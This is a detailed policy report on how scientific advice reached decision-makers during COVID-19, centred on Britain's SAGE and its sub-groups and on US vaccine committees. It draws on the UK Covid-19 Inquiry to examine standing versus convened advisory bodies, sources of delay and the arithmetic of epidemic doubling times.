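# Scientific Advisory Bodies in Fast-Moving Emergencies

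## How emergency science advice is organised in Britain and the United States

A scientific advisory body is a group of experts that gives evidence and judgement to decision-makers but has no power to decide. Governments keep many of them for ordinary business. Britain has over 70 scientific and technical committees and councils, according to *Scientific Advisory Group on Emergencies (SAGE)*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank. In an emergency, ministers want answers within days, while the evidence is thin and keeps changing. Some advisory bodies are standing bodies, which exist between emergencies with at least some of their members, staff, procedures and legal mandate in place. Others are convened bodies, which officials assemble for one emergency, choosing the participants once it has begun.

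During the COVID-19 pandemic, Britain relied mainly on the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a body convened for each emergency. The United States had no equivalent. It had two standing committees for vaccines and, for much of the rest of the response, a White House task force made up largely of officials.

Much of what outsiders know about the inner workings of the British system comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, an independent public inquiry that began in June 2022 under Baroness Heather Hallett, a retired Court of Appeal judge. She divided the work into ten modules, and Module 2 dealt with government decision-making and the advice behind it. *Core decision-making and political governance* (Hallett, 2025) drew on testimony from scientists, ministers and officials, and on papers from the time, including notes that the government's Chief Scientific Adviser wrote in the evenings.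 The Inquiry is still publishing, and its seventh report, *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2026), came out on 19 November 2026.

### Why Britain has SAGE

During the BSE ("mad cow disease") crisis of the 1980s and 1990s, ministers assured the public that British beef was safe, but in 1996 they had to announce that the disease had probably passed to people. Robert May, then Chief Scientific Adviser, afterwards published guidelines on how government should use scientific advice. Emergency advice remained improvised for some years after that. Ministers got it from specialist committees or directly from the Chief Scientific Adviser and the Chief Medical Officer, and during the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic the Chief Scientific Adviser set up a science group to provide it.

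SAGE first met for the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Dame Deirdre Hine reviewed the response to it and recommended in July 2010 that ministers receive a "unified, rounded statement of scientific advice". SAGE responded by introducing the consensus statement, a single agreed account of the evidence.

Over the following decade, officials convened SAGE for the Icelandic volcanic ash cloud, the Fukushima nuclear accident, winter floods at home and disease outbreaks abroad, according to the list of activations on its government web page, *About us*. Most of these activations were short. SAGE met once for the 2015 Nepal earthquake and five times for the Zika epidemic. For COVID-19, it met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, or about once a week. More than 350 scientists took part in or contributed to its work, usually without pay.

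### The parts of SAGE

SAGE has no standing membership. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser normally chairs it, and in a health emergency the Chief Medical Officer, the government's principal medical adviser, co-chairs. During the pandemic, these advisers were Patrick Vallance, a clinical academic with a background in pharmacology, and Chris Whitty, an epidemiologist. They chose whom to invite based on which questions seemed most pressing.

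SAGE has a permanent secretariat of civil servants in the Government Office for Science. They convene its meetings, manage its programme of work and keep it in touch with the rest of the government's crisis response. During the pandemic they also wrote the minutes of each meeting, which served as SAGE's official written advice once the two chairs had signed them off.

People attend SAGE as either participants or observers. Participants are experts from inside or outside government, and they do the debating. Observers come from departments and agencies; they may ask a question or clear up a point, and they report what they hear to their own organisations. Hallett thought the distinction necessary because it let departments follow the science without making the discussion unmanageably large. In practice the distinction was not always clear. The *SAGE 13 minutes* (2020), from the meeting of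 5 March, originally listed nearly everyone under the heading "SAGE participants", including Dominic Cummings, the Prime Minister's chief adviser, and Ben Warner, a data scientist who also worked at 10 Downing Street. An addendum lists both men among the observers and government officials.

Sub-groups do much of the detailed work, and two matter most here. SPI-M-O, the operational arm of the Scientific Pandemic Infections Group on Modelling (SPI-M), brought together epidemic modellers from several universities, who compared and challenged one another's results before anything went to SAGE. SPI-B, the Scientific Pandemic Insights Group on Behaviours, advised on how people were likely to respond to the rules. Other sub-groups covered ethnicity, social care and the environment, including how the virus spread in buildings. SPI-M (2025) describes itself in its terms of reference as an advisory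 group to the health department, and in the pandemic its operational arm reported exclusively through SAGE. SPI-B was an ad hoc group with a forerunner in the swine flu period, which officials revived in February 2020.

The New and Emerging Respiratory Virus Threats Advisory Group (NERVTAG) stayed outside this structure. It is a standing committee of the health department that assesses the risk from new respiratory viruses for the Chief Medical Officer and, through that office, for ministers. It held its first special meeting on the new coronavirus on 13 January 2020, nine days before SAGE's first meeting. Under the department's protocol, NERVTAG would have been stood down once an emergency began, but officials kept it going for its expertise. It then took on questions from SAGE, the health department and Public Health England, the public health agency of the time, while SAGE remained responsible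 for combining all the advice.

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland drew heavily on SAGE too, and during 2020 each set up its own group to apply the advice to local circumstances.

### One piece of advice, March 2020

The rule that a whole household should stay at home when one member fell ill illustrates how advice travelled, starting with the modellers. SPI-M-O's *Consensus Statement on 2019 Novel Coronavirus (Covid-19)* (2020), dated 2 March, states that the virus was highly likely to be spreading steadily within the UK already. It also explains the two quantities on which the modellers based their advice. The basic reproduction number is the average number of people one case infects in a population with no immunity, and the epidemic can grow only if this number is above one. The doubling time is how long the number of infections takes to double.

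Three days later SAGE considered what might slow the spread. It concluded that the modelling and epidemiological data supported two measures within one to two weeks. People with symptoms would stay at home for 14 days, and the rest of their household would stay at home until 14 days after the last member became unwell. About two weeks after that, people over 65 or with underlying conditions could begin to isolate themselves, a measure known as cocooning. The modellers assumed that half of people would comply with household quarantine.

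Whitty put these measures to ministers at COBR, the government's central crisis committee, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. COBR's *Novel Coronavirus Covid 19* (2020), a summary note dated the same day as the SAGE meeting, records that the Prime Minister chaired the discussion. Whitty advised that starting quarantine more than two weeks later would be too late. He also warned that older people would have to stay cocooned throughout the peak and afterwards, at some risk of loneliness. The discussion also covered the social and economic harm the measures would cause, and how to balance it against the clinical case.

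SAGE could not settle that balance. The government paper that set out its advice on 9 March, *Potential impact of behavioural and social interventions on an epidemic of Covid-19* (2020), explicitly excludes economic, operational and policy considerations. The UK Government's *SAGE Guidance* (2024) keeps the same division, making the Treasury responsible for economic advice in an emergency. Ministers are meant to combine these different kinds of advice.

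Meanwhile, in a paper of 9 March, SAGE's behavioural science sub-group, SPI-B (2020), advised Public Health England on its guidance for people isolating at home. The group discussed what would make isolation harder or easier, especially for vulnerable people, and how to encourage others to help those isolating. On 13 March SAGE acknowledged that quarantining a household raises the risk for the healthy people inside it. According to the *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020), it asked the modellers to agree a position on that risk for its next meeting.

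On 16 March, the government advised the public to follow household quarantine, self-isolation and social distancing, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*. In SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on behavioural and social interventions* (2020), dated the same day, the modellers agreed that isolating cases and households and distancing the vulnerable would very probably not stop patients from overwhelming critical care. They thought that adding general social distancing and school closures would be likely to control the epidemic. The scientists were revising their advice while ministers were still acting on the previous version. A mandatory lockdown followed on 23 March.

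Most of those scientists saw little of the last stage. Vallance and Whitty took SAGE's conclusions to ministers and, as one participant told the Inquiry, were scrupulous about not bringing discussions inside government back to SAGE. Hallett credits the arrangement with shielding the science from outside influence. It also left the scientists largely unaware of how ministers used their work.

The route through COBR did not last, as the government set up Ministerial Implementation Groups in mid-March 2020. Vallance found it less clear how scientific advice was reaching these groups, although advice still went directly into meetings at Downing Street. In May, two Cabinet committees, one for strategy and one for operations, replaced the groups, supported by a Covid-19 Taskforce of officials.

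### The American route for a vaccine

In the United States, two federal agencies each take advice on a new vaccine. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to allow the vaccine, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) then recommends who should receive it.

Pfizer and BioNTech applied on 20 November 2020 for emergency authorisation of their COVID-19 vaccine, the first to go through the system. The FDA took the application to its Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee (VRBPAC), a panel drawn mainly from universities, hospitals and research institutes. The committee met in public, by video, on 10 December. Pfizer presented its trial of about 44,000 people, the FDA's reviewers presented their own analysis, and members of the public spoke. The committee then voted 17 to 4, with one abstention, that the benefits outweighed the risks for people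 aged 16 and over. The vote did not bind the FDA, which authorised the vaccine the next day.

Authorisation made the vaccine lawful to use but did not settle who should get it, or in what order. The CDC's Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advised on those questions. Because doses were scarce, ACIP had already voted 13 to 1 on 1 December to put health workers and residents of long-term care homes first. On 12 December it voted 11 to 0, with three members recusing themselves, to recommend the Pfizer vaccine for people aged 16 and over. ACIP's recommendations become CDC policy when the agency's director adopts them, and Robert Redfield, then the director, did so that night. The first US injections outside trials followed on 14 December.

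Britain also handles vaccine advice separately from SAGE, through the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation. The committee's recommendations for England have a legal force that SAGE's advice lacks. The Institute for Government notes that the health secretary has a legal duty to ensure they take effect as far as is reasonably practicable.

Both American committees work under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA), which requires advisory committees to be fairly balanced in the points of view they represent. The act also generally requires them to announce their meetings in advance, hold them in public and make their records available.

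The White House Coronavirus Task Force coordinated the government's response as well as advising on it. President Trump's administration announced it on 29 January 2020. The health secretary, Alex Azar, led it until Vice President Mike Pence took over in late February. Its members included prominent scientists, such as Redfield and Anthony Fauci, who ran the federal institute for infectious disease research. But they were government employees, and they served alongside officials responsible for the economy, transport and homeland security. FACA does not cover committees made up wholly of full-time federal officials, and the task force did not meet in public. Readers can compare SAGE's minutes with what British ministers did, but the task force's advice is harder to separate from policy because it worked on both.

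### The Inquiry's overall verdict

In her statement on the publication of *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, Hallett said that SAGE had provided high-quality advice "at extreme pace" throughout the pandemic. SAGE came under strain because it was not designed for such broad and prolonged work and because the government did not state its objectives clearly. Ministers also repeatedly said they were "following the science", which gave the false impression that SAGE's advice alone determined policy, and some of the scientists were abused and threatened as a result. The full report identifies weaknesses in SAGE's recruitment, in how the government put questions to it and in how it communicated its advice, but finds no need for fundamental change.

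She criticised the four governments of the UK much more harshly, calling their response "too little, too late" and February 2020 "a lost month". She said the evidence suggested that starting the first lockdown a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England in the first wave by about 23,000, or 48%. That figure comes from modelling and depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved, so it is best read as a rough estimate. Other evidence supports her finding of delay, particularly the warnings that governments already had about the spread of the virus and the weakness of testing. The UK Government (2026) broadly agreed with her 19 recommendations in its formal response.

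Hallett also found that the lack of clear objectives made SAGE's advice less useful than it could have been, so the two verdicts together do not simply describe good scientists let down by bad politicians.

AI emergencies are fast-moving events, caused or driven by AI systems, that call for government decisions within days or weeks. People planning for them study this record because they expect the same difficulty getting expert judgement to ministers in time. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 12 October 2023* (2023), Stuart Wainwright, who directed the Government Office for Science during the pandemic, named artificial intelligence as a possible next big issue for that office.

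## What a standing body has ready before an emergency

Most advisory bodies are partly standing and partly convened when an emergency begins. A group that advises in an emergency needs members, a secretariat, procedures, working relationships, prepared advice, security clearances, a legal mandate and money, and it may have only some of these beforehand. At the start of 2020, SAGE had a secretariat and a written procedure but no members. Wales and Northern Ireland had no comparable group of their own.

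### Degrees of standing

ACIP, the CDC's vaccine committee, was close to being a fully standing body. Its members were already appointed, FACA governed its meetings, and the CDC had an established process for adopting its recommendations as policy, so it could vote on the Pfizer vaccine the day after the FDA authorised it.

NERVTAG, the British committee on new respiratory viruses, also had its members and staff in place before the pandemic. Peter Horby of the University of Oxford had chaired it since May 2018. Early in the pandemic it supplied working estimates of how many people the virus would infect, how long patients would stay in hospital and what share of cases would die. The modellers of SPI-M built on those estimates, according to *Formal and informal science advice in emergencies* (Whitty and Collet-Fenson, 2021). NERVTAG also provided the first list of drugs for RECOVERY, the British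 trial that found the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths. However, it had no settled role once an emergency had begun.

SPI-M also existed between emergencies, and officials had activated its operational arm, SPI-M-O, for swine flu in 2009 and for Ebola in 2014. SPI-M-O first met about COVID-19 on 27 January 2020 and then at least weekly for the rest of the year, according to *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK*. It grew to around 50 modellers.

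SAGE had much less in place. *Science advice in a crisis* (Sasse, Haddon and Nice, 2020) found that its secretariat grew from seven staff in January 2020 to more than 100 by the end of February, working in shifts around the clock. Its standard operating procedure contained lists of experts, which officials used to find the first participants. The Government Office for Science's *SAGE Checkpoint Review* (2023), an internal review that Vallance and Whitty commissioned during the pandemic, gathered the views of participants and officials. They considered the lists helpful at the start, but SAGE soon faced questions outside the listed experts' fields, and it quickly outgrew the procedure as well.

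A body's name may not show how much of it existed before an emergency. In the US, the Standing Committee on Emerging Infectious Diseases and 21st Century Health Threats was a convened body despite its title. It belongs to the National Academies, a private institution that advises the US government on science. *White House Requests National Academies Standing Committee on Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Kearney, 2020) announced on 28 February 2020 that the White House science office had asked for the committee in response to the outbreak.

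The committee of 27 experts also worked quickly. It first met on 11 March and issued its first "rapid expert consultation", on severe illness in young adults, three days later. It had produced 11 of these short papers by 8 April and 15 by the end of January 2021, according to the National Academies' *Standing Committee on Emerging Infectious Diseases and 21st Century Health Threats* (2022), its annual report for 2020. One of them, on social distancing, answered a question from the White House science office. Although the committee was new, the Academies already had a Report Review Committee to check their work, and it sped up its reviews. These figures show how quickly the committee produced papers, but not how much difference its advice made. The committee has since become a standing body in practice. The National Academies list it as in progress, with a federal preparedness agency as its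 sponsor and a duty to answer government requests at short notice.

### How SAGE starts and stops

In December 2024 the UK Government published guidance on how to activate SAGE, whom to invite and when to close it down. Only COBR can activate it. Officials should consider whether they need SAGE as soon as COBR is active, and keep the question under review. The main test is whether decisions that cut across government departments require coordinated scientific advice, and in many emergencies they do not.

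The Chief Scientific Adviser may call a "precautionary SAGE" before COBR is activated, when an escalating or imminent risk already raises scientific questions. Vallance had used this power for COVID-19, and SAGE's meeting of 22 January 2020 was a precautionary one. The guidance sets no measurable threshold for calling such a meeting, so the decision rests on one official's judgement. A precautionary meeting can start the scientific analysis, but it does not oblige ministers to meet and consider it.

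For known risks, the department in charge and the Government Office for Science should consider likely participants during planning, preferably drawing on existing advisory groups. A group that covers every relevant question can become SAGE, and one that covers only some of them can become a sub-group, as SPI-M did in 2020. A group can also stay separate, in regular contact with SAGE, if its independence is worth protecting. If nobody foresaw the emergency, the secretariat has to find participants itself through whatever contacts the department has built.

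When an unknown or unregulated contaminant exposes the public to biological agents, chemicals or radiation, the UK Health Security Agency coordinates joint scientific advice until SAGE or a local scientific cell is ready.

Security clearance should also be arranged in advance. During the pandemic, academics could not use some highly classified government data sets until officials found a workaround, which delayed the work. Under the guidance, planners who expect to need intelligence should include at least some participants with Developed Vetting clearance. Those participants and the secretariat then agree with the intelligence staff what they can share with everyone else. The Government Office for Science may also set up a sub-group of cleared experts whose conclusions are not published. In either case, some of the advice may rest on material that most of the participating scientists cannot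 examine.

SAGE normally closes when ministers no longer need to take decisions across government. Because the end of an emergency is often hard to identify, officials usually wind it down in phases. Meetings may stop while participants stay on alert. Officials then evaluate how SAGE performed and name the people responsible for acting on the lessons. According to the guidance, money becomes harder to obtain once the urgency has gone. This is a problem because a body can best prepare during quiet periods.

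### What it costs to start from nothing

The case for standing bodies assumes that a fast emergency leaves too little time to assemble a group, that experts can build trust and agree on procedures beforehand, and that the body planners build will suit the emergency that comes.

Whitty and Collet-Fenson argue that adapting existing structures is almost always more effective than setting up new ones. They note that less than 12 weeks separated the first international reports of the new infection from the first British wave. Whitty co-chaired SAGE and Collet-Fenson worked in the health department, so they are describing a system they helped to run, and they do not systematically compare it with places that set up new structures.

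Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, records that the Welsh Government set up its Technical Advisory Cell, a small coordinating team, on 27 February 2020. The wider Technical Advisory Group of experts was working as a distinct body only by the end of March, around the time of the first lockdown. Rob Orford, who chaired both, suggested to the Inquiry that setting up the cell earlier might have changed how the Welsh Government reacted from January onwards.

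Northern Ireland waited longer, until 27 April, for a group to interpret SAGE's papers for its ministers. Ian Young, the chief scientific adviser to its health department, founded the group, but he had been on sick leave from 12 February to 23 March, and his part-time post had no deputy. Northern Ireland's Chief Medical Officer, Michael McBride, told the Inquiry that small jurisdictions have too many single points of failure.

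The time needed to assemble the group explains only part of the delay. Hallett treats the late start in Northern Ireland as a symptom of the government's lack of a coherent response across its departments. Even if the group had existed in January, it would still have needed ministers to ask it questions.

SAGE also suggests that convened bodies can start quickly. It met only nine days after NERVTAG because it had staff, lists of names and scientists who knew the system. Under the guidance, local scientific cells will normally start before SAGE, partly because eminent experts are hard to assemble quickly. But officials who had a secretariat and a list of names could convene a group within days, and the large delays occurred where almost nothing existed beforehand.

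Economic advice had no such foundation. Clare Lombardelli, the Treasury's chief economic adviser, told the Inquiry that there was no "ready-made tool kit" for analysing what a pandemic would do to the economy. The Treasury and the Cabinet Office discussed an economic version of SAGE in June 2020. They dropped the idea because they were confident that the Treasury had the expertise it needed, but Hallett judged that confidence misplaced.

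### Trust, links and procedure

Several SAGE scientists had worked on the responses to foot-and-mouth disease, swine flu or Ebola. Some told Sasse and colleagues that this shared experience helped them work together and challenge one another more freely. That is an advantage for a group that has to find the errors in its own advice within a day or two.

The modellers and the behavioural scientists had no such history. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, described its links with SPI-B as "non-existent initially". This mattered because epidemic models have to include assumptions about behaviour, which was SPI-B's subject. In March 2020, for example, the modellers assumed that half of people would comply with household quarantine. The two disciplines later worked together in a sub-group on reopening schools, where they could test each other's assumptions before anything went to SAGE. Sasse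 and colleagues describe that collaboration as an exception. Members of other sub-groups complained that they did not know what questions their colleagues were answering.

NERVTAG and SPI-M-O, which both grew out of the health department's advisory system, cooperated well. This fits the view that existing committees find it easier to work together. But Hallett found that collaboration between groups relied on individuals, so having a long-established committee does not guarantee it.

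Officials also had to invent procedures during the emergency. According to the Government Office for Science, there was no formal process for creating a sub-group or bringing people into it until May 2020. In the peak weeks officials quickly set up groups on care homes and on infections caught in hospital, and drew their members from departments and from the contacts of scientists already involved. Participants lost track of who did what. Departments sometimes took questions straight to a sub-group instead of going through the secretariat. Even careful outsiders could misread the structure. Sasse and colleagues, for example, call NERVTAG a formal sub-group of SAGE, which it never was.

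Two fairly modest changes helped. Vallance held regular meetings with the chairs of the sub-groups, and the secretariat created a team to handle requests for advice. Neither required knowledge of the virus, so officials could have arranged both before 2020.

Ministers and advisers also need to know each other. A former cabinet secretary told Sasse and colleagues that the time to teach politicians about science is before a crisis, and that COVID-19 had arrived three months into a new administration. This preparation has to be repeated whenever a new minister takes over.

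### Whether the body suits the emergency

The hardest assumption to defend about a standing body is that it will suit the emergency that occurs. British pandemic planning had centred on influenza, and this shaped the advisory groups. The "I" in SPI-M originally stood for influenza, and SPI-B's forerunner dated from swine flu. At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, the Welsh Government had no model of its own. As a rough guide to the impact on Wales, it took about 5% of the UK estimates from worst-case scenarios for pandemic influenza. Funding for Welsh models came only in June 2020.

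Much of the modellers' skill carried over from influenza to the coronavirus, but other necessary knowledge lay outside the existing groups. To study how the virus travelled through buildings, SAGE created an Environmental Modelling Group that included engineers. The group's papers emphasised ventilation. SAGE could invite engineers when it needed them, whereas a committee with a fixed membership, chosen with influenza in mind, might have had none. Stuart Wainwright of the Government Office for Science argued for this flexibility at the Inquiry: "You need the expertise in the room for the situation at hand."

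When mpox broke out in 2022, British advisers had spent two years learning to work across disciplines, and the new emergency was another infectious disease. Yet the Inquiry heard that the modellers, clinicians and behavioural experts were again "somewhat siloed". Hallett took this as a sign of a systemic problem and proposed that the groups share members and papers. The mpox response suggests that working links fade, or do not carry over to the next emergency, unless somebody maintains them.

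*Improve how science advice is provided to governments* (Pielke, 2023) reports early results from a project in which more than a hundred researchers examined science advice in almost 20 countries. Formal advisory mechanisms performed unevenly, both between and within countries. This finding does not distinguish standing bodies from those convened for a particular emergency, but it suggests that having a formal body is not enough.

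The case for preparation is therefore stronger for some parts of a body than for others. Staff, clearances, contracts and ways of handling requests are useful in almost any emergency, and so are working relationships if people keep them up. A fixed membership and prepared advice are useful only so far as planners have guessed the hazard correctly. Consistent with this, Hallett recommends that each devolved government have a scientific group ready to activate at the outset of the next pandemic, but she would let SAGE's participants vary with the emergency. The UK Government likewise keeps a register of experts but insists that officials be able to look beyond it.

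### Keeping experts through a long emergency

SAGE was designed for short emergencies. After the first weeks of a crisis, a lead department would normally take over both the response and the expert advice. During the pandemic, SAGE carried on even after COBR had stopped meeting, which surprised several people with experience of earlier crises who spoke to Sasse and colleagues. Sasse and colleagues think SAGE most likely continued because it had become so prominent. Ministers had praised its advice so publicly that closing it would have looked like an attempt to suppress that advice.

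Most of SAGE's unpaid scientists kept their university jobs throughout. The government later agreed to pay for cover for their teaching. Catherine Noakes, who chaired the Environmental Modelling Group, told the Inquiry that universities received far less than the academics' time was worth. She felt that some officials forgot the outside experts had other jobs. Research funding also ran out while the virus was still spreading. John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, said that the scheme funding part of his group's work lasted at most 18 months and could not be extended. In Wales, Michael Gravenor's modelling team at Swansea University worked without payment until August 2021, and he did not think that would be feasible again.

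Government advisers were under the same strain. Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer, recalled working about 16 hours a day, seven days a week, at the beginning. Medley said that the SPI-M-O modellers made up for the lack of resources by working longer days, which was hard on them personally and perhaps reduced their performance.

The shortage also affected the advice. SPI-B had no resources to search and evaluate the many new polls, policy papers and rapid studies it needed. The Environmental Modelling Group had little capacity to review published research systematically. The evidence on both groups' questions was changing quickly, so they may well have missed useful findings.

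The Government Office for Science recorded during the emergency that the demands on participants were "unsustainable in the long term", and participants suggested using quieter periods to bring in new people and let others rest. In October 2020, Vallance told a parliamentary committee that SAGE's long-term resilience was a "big issue" and needed to be put on a formal footing, as Research Professional News reported. In *The UK response to covid-19* (2021), MPs on the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee linked the problem to structures based on shorter emergencies. They had heard a proposal to give university scientists special contracts in long health emergencies, according to Times Higher Education's *Put Sage scientists on special contracts, MPs told* (2021).

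Hallett concluded that relying on the goodwill of experts and their employers was not a "credible, sustainable or fair" way to obtain critical advice. She also doubted that scientists would volunteer so readily next time, particularly after the abuse many had suffered. Her Recommendation 5 calls for standard terms of appointment for everyone who takes part in a scientific advisory group. The terms should explain the role, its responsibilities and the likely time commitment. They should also provide payment when the work takes people away from their main jobs, support services, and advice on personal and online security.

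In its March 2026 reply, the UK Government said that SAGE participants already receive a document on their role and responsibilities, access to wellbeing services and detailed security advice. It promised to update the terms and the support by 2027. The Government Office for Science will also write guidance on when compensation "may be applicable" to universities, companies and other institutions whose staff contribute extensively during a long activation. That would pay employers, and only in some cases, whereas Hallett had asked for payment to be a standard term for any participant whose work for the group takes them away from their job. The government added that any scheme must protect SAGE's integrity and independence. The existing guidance, from 2024, covers experts' personal expenses and requires a business case for other costs.

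## How quickly advice can be given, and where delay arises

Sixty-one days passed between SAGE's first meeting on COVID-19, on 22 January 2020, and the lockdown of 23 March. Dividing the delay into five stages makes it easier to see who lost that time and how. Somebody has to notice a threat that may call for government action. Advisers then need data on its size and speed. Officials or ministers have to frame a question that the advisers can answer, the advisers have to agree on an answer, and ministers have to decide what to do. These stages overlap, and a government may go through them several times as the evidence changes. Delays at different stages need different remedies. More frequent meetings, for example, speed up deliberation but do not help a laboratory process more tests.

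### The arithmetic of delay

When an epidemic grows at a steady rate, the number of infections multiplies by 2^(d/T) over d days, where T is the doubling time in days. In mid-March 2020 SAGE was working with a doubling time of five days or a little more, but the true figure was probably between three and four. The table shows how much infections grow during delays of different lengths.

| Delay | Doubling time of 5 days | Doubling time of 3 days |
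|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 7 days | 2.6 times | 5.0 times |
| 14 days | 7 times | 25 times |
| 21 days | 18 times | 128 times |

A mistake about the doubling time therefore matters more the longer the delay lasts. It also gives a false idea of how much time is left. If hospitals can cope with eight times their current number of patients, three doublings will fill them, which takes 15 days in the slower epidemic and nine in the faster one.

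The formula describes unrestrained growth, so it overstates the harm of waiting once people have begun to avoid one another or enough are immune to slow the spread. Few people in Britain were immune in March 2020, but many were already changing their behaviour in the week before lockdown.

### Noticing the threat

Britain's scientific advisers saw the danger early. Whitty requested the first SAGE meeting, and the *Precautionary SAGE 1 minutes* (2020) list a review of NERVTAG's conclusions as an item of business. On 28 January SAGE said the government would have to change its approach if there was sustained transmission between people outside China or a severe case in the UK. The next day Whitty told COBR that a pandemic was plausible.

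On 4 February Whitty briefed the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, in person. He thought UK deaths might well reach 100,000 to 300,000 if the virus caused a pandemic. Ten days later he told the Cabinet that, unless the virus died out naturally, he expected up to half the population to have symptoms. The Office of the Chief Medical Officer gave this chronology in its closing statement to the Inquiry. It was defending its own record, but it cited documents from the time for almost every step.

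Johnson did not chair a COBR meeting on the virus until 2 March, almost four weeks after that briefing, although pandemics had topped the government's register of national risks for years. Whitty told the Inquiry that the system would probably have reacted differently if the head of MI5, the domestic security service, had warned of 100,000 deaths from a terrorist attack. He thought governments treat natural hazards differently from hostile threats.

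Vallance described another obstacle in his oral evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). A review he commissioned before the pandemic found that only 10% of entrants to the civil service's graduate leadership scheme had a degree in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or medicine. As a result, he said, there was not always "a good receiving system for science".

Hallett called this period a lost month. All four governments knew that, in the reasonable worst case, up to 80% of the population would catch the virus, but they did not speed up their response.

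The scientists were slower to notice how far the virus had spread inside Britain. By 5 March, intensive care units had found patients with COVID-19 who had not travelled abroad, so one of the two developments that SAGE had named in January had occurred. SAGE advised ministers that day to plan for household isolation, but the *SAGE 13 minutes* record that there were no scientific grounds to move away from containment, the attempt to stop the virus establishing itself. Pym reports in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment* that the Inquiry found containment had failed by 12 March. The experts did not know how widely the virus was spreading, so they had not advised abandoning containment. Whitty also did not want the UK to be the first country to abandon it.

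### Data and the doubling time

SAGE had little reliable information about how fast the epidemic was spreading. On 17 March the UK had 1,950 confirmed cases and could carry out about 6,000 tests a day, according to the *SAGE 17 minutes* (2020). A day earlier SAGE had estimated, with "great uncertainty", that there might be 5,000 to 10,000 new cases every day, which would be far more in one day than laboratories had confirmed in total.

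The data were also old. On 13 March SAGE concluded that the UK had more cases than it had expected, because figures took five to seven days to reach the modellers. In that time, infections grow by a factor of 2.0 to 2.6 if they double every five days, and by 3.2 to 5.0 if they double every three. An error in the estimated doubling time compounds the error from old data, because modellers need the doubling time to bring old figures up to date.

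SAGE did not yet think that the epidemic was growing faster than it had assumed. On 13 March it thought the UK was still on broadly the same trajectory. *Sixteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19), 16th March 2020* (2020), the minutes of its next meeting, gives a doubling time of five to six days. On 18 March SAGE still considered a doubling time of five to seven days a reasonable assumption.

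SPI-M-O's modellers found the first clear sign of faster growth on 20 March, when they estimated that the number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care was doubling every three to five days. SAGE narrowed this to three to four days on 23 March, the day of the lockdown. Patients usually reach intensive care well after they catch the virus, so these estimates reflected how fast infections were growing earlier in the month.

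A busy reader could easily have missed the revision. The opening summary of the *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020) includes the higher-than-expected reproduction number but not the doubling time, which appears in a single sentence further down, with no mention that SAGE had been using a much longer one five days before. Neil Ferguson, a modeller at Imperial College London who took part in SAGE, was more direct in June 2020, when he told MPs that the epidemic had been doubling every three to four days before lockdown, instead of the five to six that scientists had estimated (Medical Xpress, 2020).

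### The dispute over Vallance's account

Vallance has dated the discovery about a week earlier than the minutes do. In July 2020 he told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that SAGE had changed its advice in the middle of March because the doubling time was down to three days. He gave a similar account to the Inquiry, to which he submitted a written statement, *Second Witness Statement of Sir Patrick Vallance* (2023). He said the new understanding on the weekend of 14 and 15 March was that the virus was more widespread than anyone had realised and was accelerating faster.

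In a letter to the Inquiry, which he posted on the blog julesandjames, the climate scientist James Annan compared this evidence with the minutes. He added that Vallance had told a televised press conference on 16 March that the epidemic would double every five days or so. Annan suggested that Vallance had confused that weekend with the following one.

Annan is very probably right about the doubling time. Some modellers may already have suspected faster growth, since minutes record only what a group has agreed. But Vallance is very unlikely to have told the public that the doubling time was five days if he had just learned that it was three.

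The evidence better supports the rest of Vallance's account. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, it was clear by 13 March that there were several times more cases than scientists had estimated. If there are four times as many infections as expected, the epidemic is two doublings further along, and the government has ten fewer days to act at the rate SAGE was assuming. That would justify more urgent advice even if the growth rate had not changed. In its minutes of 16 March, SAGE attributed its change of advice to accumulating data, including data on critical care capacity.

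The record for 13 March also exists in two versions. An earlier text, *Fifteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19), 13th March 2020* (2020), states that the UK is "further ahead on the epidemic curve" and that household isolation should begin "as soon as practical". The published *SAGE 15 minutes* use softer wording and state that there are no strong scientific grounds to hasten or delay the measures. The Office of the Chief Medical Officer dates the rewording to 16 March. Anyone relying on the published version may therefore underestimate the urgency of the original advice.

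Annan also disputes that SAGE was pressing for strict measures while ministers delayed for a week. The minutes partly support each side. On 16 March, SAGE wanted additional social distancing "as soon as possible". Two days later it advised closing schools and said that, if further measures were needed, it would be better to take them early. But it also expected the measures already announced to have a significant effect if people complied, and neither set of minutes records a request for a general stay-at-home order. A minister could reasonably have read this as advice to add measures quickly, one after another.

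### Framing the question

SAGE could advise on timing only once it knew what the government was trying to achieve. Johnson said on 16 March that the aim was to "delay and flatten the peak" (Rev, *Boris Johnson Coronavirus Speech Transcript*, 2020). The advisers had been working towards a similar aim for weeks. In an email to Vallance on 22 February, Whitty wrote that China had thrown "the kitchen sink" at the virus and that Britain would have to be more targeted. He wanted SAGE to identify the measures most likely to bring the reproduction number below one, and ideally to rule out those unlikely to work.

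The question was largely when to introduce each measure. SAGE gave a window of one to two weeks for introducing household isolation, with the exact timing to depend on how the epidemic progressed. In the week between the earliest and latest dates, infections could grow by a factor of 2.6 to 5.

SAGE also expected to wait two to three weeks to see a measure's effect. If the measure failed, infections could grow at least sevenfold in that time, and more than a hundredfold under the worst combination in the table. Such a long delay makes it impossible to control an epidemic precisely. According to the BBC, Vallance later said the scientists had been "wrong" to believe they could apply measures precisely enough to produce a manageable wave.

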